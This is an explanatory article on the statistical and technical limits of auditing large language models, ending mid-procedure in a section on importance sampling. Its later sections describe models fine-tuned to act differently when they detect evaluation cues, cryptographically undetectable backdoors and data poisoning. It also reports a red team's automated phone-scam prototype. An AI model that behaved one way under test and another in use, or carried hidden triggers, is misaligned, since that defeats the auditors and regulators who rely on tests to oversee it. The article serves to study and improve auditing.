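# Why Auditing Large Language Models Is Hard: Open-Ended Output and the Search for Systematic Methods

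## What an audit of a language model tries to find out

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, and people use it to answer questions, draft letters, write software and operate other programs. An audit is a structured attempt to find out how the model behaves and report the findings to people with a stake in them, such as customers, regulators or the developer's board.

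Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, list earlier procedures for auditing recruitment tools, search engines and medical diagnostic systems, each of which has a fairly narrow job. A language model is instead what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of such a model, or every way it might answer badly.

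### How a model produces an answer

A language model builds its answer one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It starts from the prompt, which is the text the user supplies, and computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The better a token fits as the next piece of text, the higher its logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

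A setting called the temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token i has logit z_i and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing it is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only three tokens are in contention, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 the leading token's share rises to 87 per cent, and at T = 2 it falls to 51. Each token then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so an unlikely draw near the start can send the whole answer in another direction. An answer that begins with "Sorry" and one that begins with "Sure" rarely end up in the same place.

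According to *A Survey on GPT-3* (Zong and Krishnamachari, 2022), an introduction to the model that OpenAI published in 2020, the software always picks the most probable token at a temperature of zero, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. In practice, answers still vary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, attributes this variation to causes outside the sampling step, such as how a provider batches requests from many users. Batching changes the order of the arithmetic, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

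One answer is therefore only one sample of the model's output, and a model that refuses a request on the first attempt may comply on the second. For this reason, NAAIMES advises evaluators to run each test item several times. Its guidance also warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the response as R = L(P; φ), where L is the system, P is the prompt and φ is everything else that governs the output, including the temperature, the length limit and the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's text. An auditor who records only the model's name has left out φ, and another auditor may get different results from what looks like the same model.

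An agent is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold, that treats certain pieces of the model's text as commands. If the model writes a command to open a web page or run some code, the scaffold executes it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. This loop may run for many steps without a person watching. Agents widen the range of failures an auditor has to consider, because a bad output can now delete a file or send a payment to the wrong account. Whether a command is harmful also often depends on the state of the machine when it runs.

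### Audits, benchmarks and red teams

Mökander and colleagues define auditing as "a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence" about an entity's actions or properties, and communicating the results to the relevant stakeholders. The entity can be an AI system, an organisation, a process or a combination of these. Their definition covers both external audits and internal ones, which a unit inside the company carries out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the most capable systems. Third parties with access to non-public information verify the developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Under either definition, auditors have to find out how the model itself behaves, which is hard because its output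 is open-ended.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring rule. If the questions are multiple-choice, a program checks the model's choices against an answer key. If they are open-ended, many answers may be acceptable, so the benchmark's designers write a rubric, a list of criteria for each score, and a person or a second language model applies it. Benchmarks are popular largely because they are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes them as a common measurement instrument that cannot meet every evaluation objective. NAAIMES warns that once evaluators decide to automate the scoring, they tend to drift away from what they wanted to know and towards whatever a machine can score easily.

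Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its failures. A red teamer can change approach after every answer, and may disguise a request, encode it, or add an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here's". According to Chouldechova and colleagues, red teaming traditionally yielded qualitative information about weak points, but teams increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of attacks counted as successful by a judge, which is the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure. Red teaming with a fixed list of attacks and an automatic judge is hard to distinguish from a benchmark, and the two labels overlap in practice. An audit may use both red teaming and benchmarks, but the auditor must also explain what the results establish about the target.

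What an auditor can do also depends on access. Brundage and colleagues define black-box access as the ability only to send prompts and observe outputs. White-box access covers everything, including the weights (the numbers set by training), the architecture and the training data. Gray-box access lies between them and may include the logits or the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In the example above, a black-box auditor who drew ten times would have about a 39 per cent chance of never seeing the 9 per cent token, while an auditor with the logits could get its probability directly. A behaviour that spans a whole paragraph is harder to measure, since no single logit corresponds to it.

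### A loan classifier and a chat assistant

A hypothetical bank uses a program to approve or refuse loans. An auditor wants to know whether the program treats two groups of applicants alike, and obtains its decisions for 1,000 people from each group, along with a reliable record of who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 (60%) | 525 (52.5%) |
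| Would repay | 600 | 500 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 540 (90%) | 450 (90%) |
| Would default | 400 | 500 |
| Approved among those who would default | 60 (15%) | 75 (15%) |

The approval gap is 7.5 percentage points. If the applicants are random samples, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 12 points for the true gap, and a larger sample would narrow it. The program favours group A by the standard of equal approval rates, but it makes errors at identical rates in both groups, and a defender of the bank would say that fairness requires equal error rates. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness exclude one another and that the choice between them is normative. Once somebody has made that choice, the audit is arithmetic, because every possible output is a yes or a no and every applicant has a row in the data.

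Auditors can treat a language model the same way if they confine it to giving scores. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between groups in how well a system ranks texts, where a perfect ranking would put every toxic comment above every harmless one. Their method fits two stand-in models that match all the scores seen so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. It then queries the texts whose scores differ most between the two models, and stops when their gaps are close together. On a comment-moderation system in which they had planted a bias, the method came within 0.02 of the true gap after 144 queries on average, against 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. With GPT-4.1-mini matching biographies to professions, the figures were 340 and 1,748. Each result depends on a pool of about 50,000 texts already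 labelled with the correct answers and groups. The GPT-4.1-mini audit covered only the model's scores, not the open-ended text it can also write.

Now suppose the same bank puts a chat assistant on its website. Customers may ask about interest rates, but also about a divorce, a suspicious text message or a poem for a retiring colleague. The auditor has to decide which of these requests to test and how to word them. The data has no column for the customer's group, but the model may infer it from a name, a dialect or a passing mention of a mosque. The assistant answers in paragraphs, which may encourage one customer to apply and suggest that another improve their credit record first. A third reply may be polite and correct but leave out the right to appeal. The auditor must decide which of these differences are failures before counting anything.

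That decision has no neutral default. Mökander and colleagues note that people disagree about what counts as hate speech or disinformation, and that no single condition of validity applies to all kinds of utterance, so auditors lack an agreed baseline. A precise rule doesn't solve this by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that one could define bad behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program could score that rule perfectly, but the result would have no bearing on safety. They separate the criterion the auditor cares about, s, from the judge J that applies a workable version of it. The distinction hardly matters in the loan audit, where a yes is unambiguous, but every figure an auditor reports about a chat assistant depends on it.

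### The difficulty as researchers saw it in 2022

In a short passage on auditing, Zong and Krishnamachari attributed the difficulty of interpreting a large language model to its "unconstrained output space", the set of all texts it could produce. They added that "there is no systematic way to unravel model's problematic behavior". The OpenAI measures they reported were modest. An automatic filter classified each piece of GPT-3's output as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and the system used that label to suppress the text or display it with a warning. OpenAI also collected feedback from users.

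The filter was still a test version with a documented raised rate of false alarms. In one case it flagged a statement as unsafe that was entirely positive but contained the word "lesbian". User feedback came from people of varied backgrounds, but it came slowly and did not help those who had already read the harmful text. Neither measure is an audit under the definition that Mökander and colleagues gave a year later, since a filter handles answers one by one and does not show how the model behaves overall.

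Academic researchers had gone further, as the survey's section on bias shows. One group asked GPT-3 for stories and found that it associated male characters with topics such as war and politics, and female characters with family and emotions. Another asked the model medical questions and found that it was 3.6 per cent more likely to refuse pain treatment when the patient was Black. The pain test works because it limits the model to two outcomes, treat or refuse, which can be compared by race in the same way as a loan classifier's decisions. It would not detect bias in a model that granted the treatment but lectured one group of patients about addiction. In both studies, the researchers also knew which bias they were looking for before they wrote a prompt.

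### Checking, estimating and discovering

People use the word "audit" for three tasks that call for different evidence. An auditor may check whether the model ever shows a behaviour specified in advance, estimate how often it does so, or try to discover behaviours that nobody has specified. For the bank's assistant, an auditor might check whether it ever tells customers that they cannot appeal a refusal when they can, or estimate the share of conversations in which this happens.

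Checking is easiest when the answer is yes, because one clear transcript proves that the model can produce the behavior. The auditor needs a sound way to judge the output, but the vast output space causes little other trouble. A negative answer is harder to establish because the auditor has tried only some prompts and drawn only some answers. How much can be concluded from not finding the behavior is partly a mathematical question. Such checks make up a large part of what Mökander and colleagues call a compliance audit, a comparison with predefined standards. They argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, partly because settled standards did not yet exist and partly because developers can adapt one model to so many uses.

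To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, an auditor needs a population of prompts as well as a judge. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, the auditor picks a distribution D of prompts and, for prompts in their original wording, estimates the probability that s(R; P) = 1 when P comes from D and R = L(P; φ). The choice of D can matter as much as the model. A rate measured on hostile prompts is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary customers, and vice versa. Hartmann and colleagues make the related point that red teaming produces evidence of failures without estimating how common they are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight test suites and judged current benchmarks adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. For common, well-defined behaviours, then, the 2022 complaint about the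 lack of a systematic way no longer holds in general. The sampling methods exist, but the choice of prompts and the quality of the judge remain open issues.

That complaint still applies most strongly to discovery. No probability can be written down for a behaviour that has no criterion s, and a criterion can be written only after somebody has thought of the harm. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), members of Microsoft's red team, say that benchmarks measure preexisting notions of harm and so cannot be used when a new capability brings an unfamiliar one. Their example is persuasion. To see what a more persuasive model might make possible, the team prompted a model to adopt a scammer's goal, connected it to software for hearing and speaking, and built a working prototype of an automated telephone scam.

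Automated search helps with part of this. *ProEval* (2026) treats finding failures and estimating average performance as separate mathematical problems. Finding failures means searching for regions of the input space where a score crosses a threshold, while estimating performance means averaging over the whole space. Such a search needs a score defined in advance. It can find surprising prompts that trigger a known failure, but this achieves less than recognising a new kind of failure. *ProEval* also notes that several earlier attack programs often rely on harmful behaviours that people specified beforehand.

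Other proposals involve more people in testing. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends public red teaming, in which participants with no training in attacks look for "off-label" uses and for failures across cultures and languages that experts may not anticipate. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a US government pilot that adds field tests with human users to model testing and red teaming, and aims to catch effects "not known ahead of time". Collective Intelligence Project's *Assessing Large Language Models* uses similar reasoning when it argues that a small team of testers will not think of uses that millions of people will stumble on. OpenAI's collection of user feedback in 2022 already served part of this purpose, though only after a user had met the failure.

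## How large the output space is and what testing can prove

The size of the "unconstrained output space" that Zong and Krishnamachari blamed in 2022 can be calculated. GPT-2, the OpenAI model before GPT-3, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Any of them can come next at each step, so there are 50,257^100, or about 10^470, possible answers of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A computer checking a billion billion answers a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36. There are also about 10^470 possible 100-token prompts, and a conversation with five prompts and five answers of this length has about 10^4,700 possible transcripts.

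Nearly all of these texts are gibberish that a model would practically never produce. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how strongly probability concentrates on the rest. They start from the entropy H of a model's answers to a prompt, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The effective number of answers is exp(H), the number of faces on a fair die that would be equally unpredictable. For answers of N tokens, the N-th root of that number is the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step.

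In the Llama models tested, alignment tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall by as much as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. A model that kept a branching factor of 1.2 for 100 tokens would have about 83 million effective answers to a prompt.

That is far smaller than 10^470, but rare answers still matter to an auditor. At each step, Yang and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, which together made up 90 per cent of the probability, so their figures leave out the unlikely continuations where an unusual failure may begin. They also found that unexpected text in the context raises the branching factor again. Even if each prompt has a narrow range of answers, an auditor can't control which prompts users write.

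### Why size alone is no obstacle

A huge population is not hard to measure if all one wants is an average. Pollsters question about a thousand people whether a country has five million inhabitants or a billion. For a random sample of n prompts, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the failure rate in the sample differs from the true rate by more than t:

P(error > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

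The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference that the bank assistant's traffic could have taken 10^470 forms. With t at three percentage points and the right-hand side at 5 per cent, n is about 2,050. An auditor who can draw that many conversations at random from the assistant's real traffic, and judge them correctly, can estimate the share of bad answers to within three points.

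But a margin of three points is too wide to measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. The auditor also can't tell from an average which of the untested prompts would fail. The average applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data with little snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

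Kaur makes the same point more generally. Suppose a model fails on exactly those prompts that tests almost never include and users almost always send. The test will almost certainly find no failures, but the model will fail nearly all the time in use. To conclude anything about use, an auditor has to assume some link between the test prompts and the real ones, and the test results cannot establish that link.

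### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of prompts and an auditor tries n of them independently. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so the whole test comes back clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves open at the 95 per cent level, set that probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

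Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require drug companies to use 3/n as the upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not occur in a trial of n patients. Similarly, 3,000 prompts without a failure rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5 in 100 such tests would find no failures, not that this particular model has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

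For AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, Kaur calculates that a run with no failures puts an upper bound of one in 174 on the failure rate. The largest of the eight suites in Kaur's audit has 2,100 prompts, and a run with no failures would lower that bound to one in 701.

A model that fails once in a million queries has a 99.7 per cent chance, or (1 − 0.000001)^3,000, of passing a 3,000-prompt test without a failure. In a service that handles a billion queries a day, the same model would produce about 1,000 failures a day. A clean test also does not rule out a failure rate just under one in 1,000, which would mean almost a million failures a day. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure at least once, the auditor would need about three million prompts and a reliable judgement of every answer. Whether 1,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on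 what they are. Clumsy poems would not trouble the bank, but it might be troubled if 1,000 customers received wrong advice about their right to appeal.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

A regulator often has to choose between two descriptions of a model, such as a developer's claim to have halved the failure rate and a critic's claim that nothing has changed. Kaur compares an elevated failure rate p_u with an acceptable rate p_s. A clean result has probability (1 − p_u)^n under the elevated rate and (1 − p_s)^n under the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

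Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the odds that the model has the elevated rate by Λ gives the odds after the test. A Λ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a Λ near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.001 and an acceptable rate of 0.0005, Λ is 0.77. Someone who gave the elevated rate a 50 per cent probability before the test would lower it to 43.5 per cent.

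The table repeats this calculation for other rates, with the acceptable rate always half the elevated one. The chance of a clean result is calculated for a model that has the elevated rate.

| Elevated failure rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | Λ, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 100,000 prompts | Λ, 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
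| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 0.005% | 0.007 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 36.8% | 0.61 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.95% | 0.9997 | 90.5% | 0.95 |

For small rates, Λ is approximately exp(−n(p_u − p_s)), so the number of prompts needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an illustrative limit on what a laboratory could run. With that many prompts, a clean result halves the odds only if the elevated rate is at least 1.4 × 10^−5, or about one in 72,000. A model with a failure rate just below that could produce nearly 14,000 failures in a day of a billion queries.

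Kaur chose a halved rate for the comparison because safety reports most often claim a reduction of that size. If the alternative is a model that never fails, the ratio for 520 prompts at a rate of 0.001 falls from 0.77 to 0.59, which is still weak evidence.

The evidence a regulator should demand depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur's decision rule requires Λ to be 0.01 or less. Meeting that threshold takes 915 clean prompts for an elevated rate of one in 100, and 92,097 for one in 10,000.

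Benchmarks are more informative about frequent failures than their critics might expect. Even a result of one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for a failure rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent, since we would expect about five failures at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower one.

### Better tests and larger tests

The same formula applies when a skilled red team replaces a fixed list of prompts. Let q_1 be the chance that the team elicits the failure in a single attempt if the model is unsafe, and q_0 the chance if the model is acceptable. If none of n independent attempts elicits the failure, then Λ = [(1 − q_1) / (1 − q_0)]^n.

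Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, Λ is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence if the corresponding rates were 0.001 and 0.0005. If a campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of both kinds of model, Λ is 1 when it fails, and the failure gives the auditor no evidence about which kind of model is being tested. A test's ability to distinguish the two therefore depends on the gap between q_1 and q_0, and a high attack success rate alone is not enough.

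These figures are illustrations, and real values are hard to obtain. To estimate q_1, the auditor needs to run the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw. Estimating q_0 requires models known to be acceptable, and people may not agree on which those are when the behaviour is open-ended. Other methods get more from each query than plain sampling, for instance by steering towards likely failures.

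All of these calculations assume independent trials. Benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. If prompts come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, the usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. Adaptive red teaming violates the independence assumption even more, because an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

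Kaur uses Anthropic's published account of its Claude 2 model to show why it matters whether a test counts prompts or answers. Four of 328 test prompts drew at least one answer that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. But testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the document does not give the number of harmful answers among those 1,640. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that draw a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is the more relevant figure for users.

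The calculations also assume a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge counts more answers as failures, which raises p even though the model has not changed. A judge that misses failures weakens the bound. If it catches half of them, the rule of three limits the rate of detected failures to 3/n, but the true rate may be up to 6/n.

### Why software coverage does not carry over

Software engineers also work with programs that have too many possible inputs to try, so they test the program's structure. Suppose the bank's old loan program refuses anyone with an income below 20,000 and sends everyone else on to a credit check. A tester can send one applicant down each of these two branches and report branch coverage, the share of branches that the tests have executed. Applicants with incomes of 30,000 and 31,000 belong to the same equivalence class, a set of inputs that the program treats alike,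 so one can stand in for the other. Both shortcuts depend on a programmer having written each branch to do a particular job.

A language model has no such branches. Its software performs essentially the same multiplications and additions for every prompt, only on different numbers, so a single prompt executes nearly all of the code. Equivalence classes are also hard to find, because the model can treat prompts differently even when they mean the same thing to a person. Kaur cites published attacks that got past refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or framing it as role-play.

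Researchers looked for a substitute inside the network, which is made up of neurons, small units that each compute a number and pass it on. In its classic form, neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to DeepXplore, a testing method from 2017. Researchers hoped that a set of tests that activated more of the network would also explore more of its behaviour.

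High neuron coverage is easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100 per cent, and reports that faulty behaviour still appeared afterwards. A later criterion called NLC measures how the outputs of neurons in a layer vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that NLC breaks basic principles of coverage, because its score can fall when a tester adds a test and can depend on the order in which the tests run.

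Most of that work concerned networks that classify images. Ren and colleagues tried seven coverage criteria on five language models built on the transformer, the design behind current chatbots. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than noisy inputs did. This suggests that coverage responded to an input's novelty and had little to do with whether the model got it wrong. Using coverage to guide test generation increased the yield of error-causing inputs by less than 5 per cent. The criteria were better at measuring diversity. They tracked how widely the test inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how many categories the inputs covered in 30. An auditor could use them to notice that a test set lacks variety, but not to certify that it is complete.

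Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, offers an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes single neurons as "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several kinds of feature, and concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons or layers. If a neuron were active for both French verbs and threats, a French grammar exercise would count as covering it, but the auditor would learn nothing about threats.

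One proposed reason that some neurons are polysemantic (have several meanings) is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove this. Test coverage would still be difficult even if every neuron had a single meaning, because behaviour depends on combinations of neurons, and 100 neurons that are each on or off can form about 10^30 combinations.

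Auditors can still write a list of situations to test, such as 40 banking topics in 12 languages, and measure how much of it they have covered. They learn little from that measurement about situations missing from the list, whereas full branch coverage of a program at least guarantees that every branch has run once.

### Models that differ only outside the tests

The statistical bounds assume that a failing prompt has some chance of appearing in the test. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers what happens when it has none. The theorem has three premises:

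- The auditor observes the model on a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour may depend on cues that tend to accompany testing.
- Two possible models behave identically throughout the tested set and differently somewhere outside it.

No test confined to that set can therefore tell the two models apart. The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its successive prompts and answers. If both models give each answer in the tested set the same probability, every transcript is equally likely under both, and so is every score computed from the transcripts. Repeating the test doesn't help, because it only produces more data from the same distribution.

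Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes the safe route when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. Across 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. Under the conditions of use, their failure rates were 0.024 and 48.4 per cent.

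Audits are indisputably finite, so the theorem depends mainly on the premise that the two models agree on every tested interaction and differ elsewhere. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that premise. The proof doesn't need the cues, but they suggest how a real model might come to satisfy the premise. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit, "not intended as a universal impossibility result". It establishes that such pairs of models are possible, but not how often training produces them.

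An auditor can try to make the premise false by drawing tests at random from interactions in actual use. The possible tests then include the places where the models differ, and the rule of three applies again. In the lava example, five episodes drawn from the conditions of use would have had a 96 per cent chance of exposing the second agent, while 100,000 episodes with guardrails did not expose it. This is harder to arrange for a chat assistant, because real conversations are private and users change what they ask after the release. Detecting failures that are rare in use would still require very large samples.

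The cues also limit how different the two kinds of behaviour can be. If a model can learn about its situation only through what it observes, its behaviour cannot carry more information about whether it is under test than those observations do. From this, Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on V, the largest possible difference between the probability of any behaviour in testing and in use:

V ≤ √(2I)

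Here I is the amount of information that the observations reveal about the setting, measured in nats. If I is 0.005 nats, the probabilities can differ by at most 10 percentage points. If the observations fully reveal which of two equally likely settings applies, I is 0.69 nats and the bound permits any difference. Making tests look more like ordinary use therefore helps by reducing I. But a gap of 10 points would still be enormous for a behaviour that should never happen, so the bound gives little reassurance about rare harms unless I is extremely small.

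To show that a language model can satisfy the premises, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to output one harmless label after an instruction announcing an evaluation and another after an instruction announcing deployment. The model chose the correct label every time on new prompts. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases. The experiment shows that developers can deliberately use ordinary training to make a model behave differently when told it is being evaluated. It isn't evidence that released models do this, which would need experiments on those models.

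Srivastava replaces the all-or-nothing premise with probabilities. Suppose a hidden trigger appears with probability ε in each test prompt and δ in each prompt during use, and that a safe and an unsafe model differ only when it appears. The chance that m random tests never meet the trigger is (1 − ε)^m, in which case the auditor has seen nothing to separate the two models. Whatever estimate the auditor then makes, it must be wrong for at least one of them. The average error for the worse case is at least

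(δL / 4)(1 − ε)^m

where L is the additional expected harm when the trigger appears, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 3,000 tests, ε at one in 100,000, δ at 10 per cent and L at 1, the error is at least 2.4 percentage points. The test data alone would give the auditor no sign of it.

The error is that large only because the trigger is much more common in use than in testing. If both rates were one in 100,000, the same formula would give a minimum error of only about 2.4 in a million. Srivastava also considers auditors who choose each query based on earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered through the input space without any pattern, this does not help them, since each query still hits a trigger with probability ε. Real failures may have patterns that a search can follow, and Srivastava states that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models behave this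 way.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

In these examples, a lucky prompt could still expose the flaw. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant a flaw that testers have practically no chance of finding, even by luck. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The classifier performs well on the bank's own validation data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

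By the theorem, a trainer can turn any classifier into one with such a backdoor. Someone without the key, even if they can query both the original and the altered classifier, cannot find a single input on which the two disagree with any feasible amount of computing. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which others can check but cannot feasibly forge. Nobody has proved this assumption, though much of internet security depends on it.

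A failure that occurs once in a million prompts shows up after a few million, but the bank could not find this backdoor with any feasible number of prompts. A cleverer search would not find it either, as long as the searcher lacks the key and the cryptographic assumption holds. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a white-box version, under other cryptographic assumptions, for some specific learning methods, including one that trains simple networks with a single hidden layer. For these methods, even an auditor with the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell a clean model from a backdoored one. The theorems concern classifiers, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this result for large language models.

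The theorem also requires someone who plants the backdoor deliberately and has the right kind of control over training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot get this protection. If training on labelled examples can teach the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, however, and an attacker can make them scarce. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training, as the 2022 white-box constructions do.

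Where the theorem does apply, the bank needs some protection other than testing. The company could prove that it ran the agreed training procedure with honest randomness, though this takes considerably more computing than the training itself. Alternatively, the bank could try to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that this is sometimes possible, even for a user who sees only inputs and outputs. Their methods rely on being able to work out the correct answer for one input from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs, so that the user can avoid submitting the suspicious input. This depends on the structure of the correct answers, and it is difficult to see what that structure would be for a paragraph of advice about a loan.

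## Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

Once an auditor has named a behaviour, they can measure it at rates well below the 3/n limit that the rule of three sets for a clean test. A failure may be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because the prompts that can trigger it do so in only a small share of sampled answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A benchmark that samples one answer per prompt can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers from one that never fails.

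### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing with a single answer per request misses. They took 313 harmful requests from the public test set StrongREJECT and put them, without disguise or trickery, to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. For each request, they took one greedy answer, at temperature 0, and then drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1. A judge model scored every answer between 0 and 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

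| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of draws also affected which model looked safer. With few draws, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 draws per request, Llama answered more of them harmfully.

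The right-hand column gives the share of requests that produced at least one failure in 10,000 draws, not the failure rate per answer. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure in that many draws. A request can therefore count towards Llama's 74 per cent even if the model refuses it 9,999 times out of 10,000. By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63 per cent for a model that never failed. The judge flagged only 17.9 per cent of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that its false-alarm rate on that model's answers was lower, at no more than about one in 50,000.

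Repeated sampling is expensive. This experiment took more than three million answers per model.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling takes less computation. It draws answers from a different model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant whether they can appeal a refused loan. The assistant answers correctly 99.8 per cent of the time, wrongly says that no appeal is possible 0.15 per cent of the time, and names the wrong department 0.05 per cent of the time, so its elicitation probability for a wrong answer is 0.2 per cent. The auditor does not know this figure, but can use the model's weights to compute the probability of any particular answer.

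The auditor also has a second model, called the proposal, which gives wrong answers half the time. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw 100 answers from the proposal.
2. Have the judge mark each one as a failure or not.
3. For each failure, divide the target's probability of giving that answer by the proposal's. This ratio is the answer's weight.
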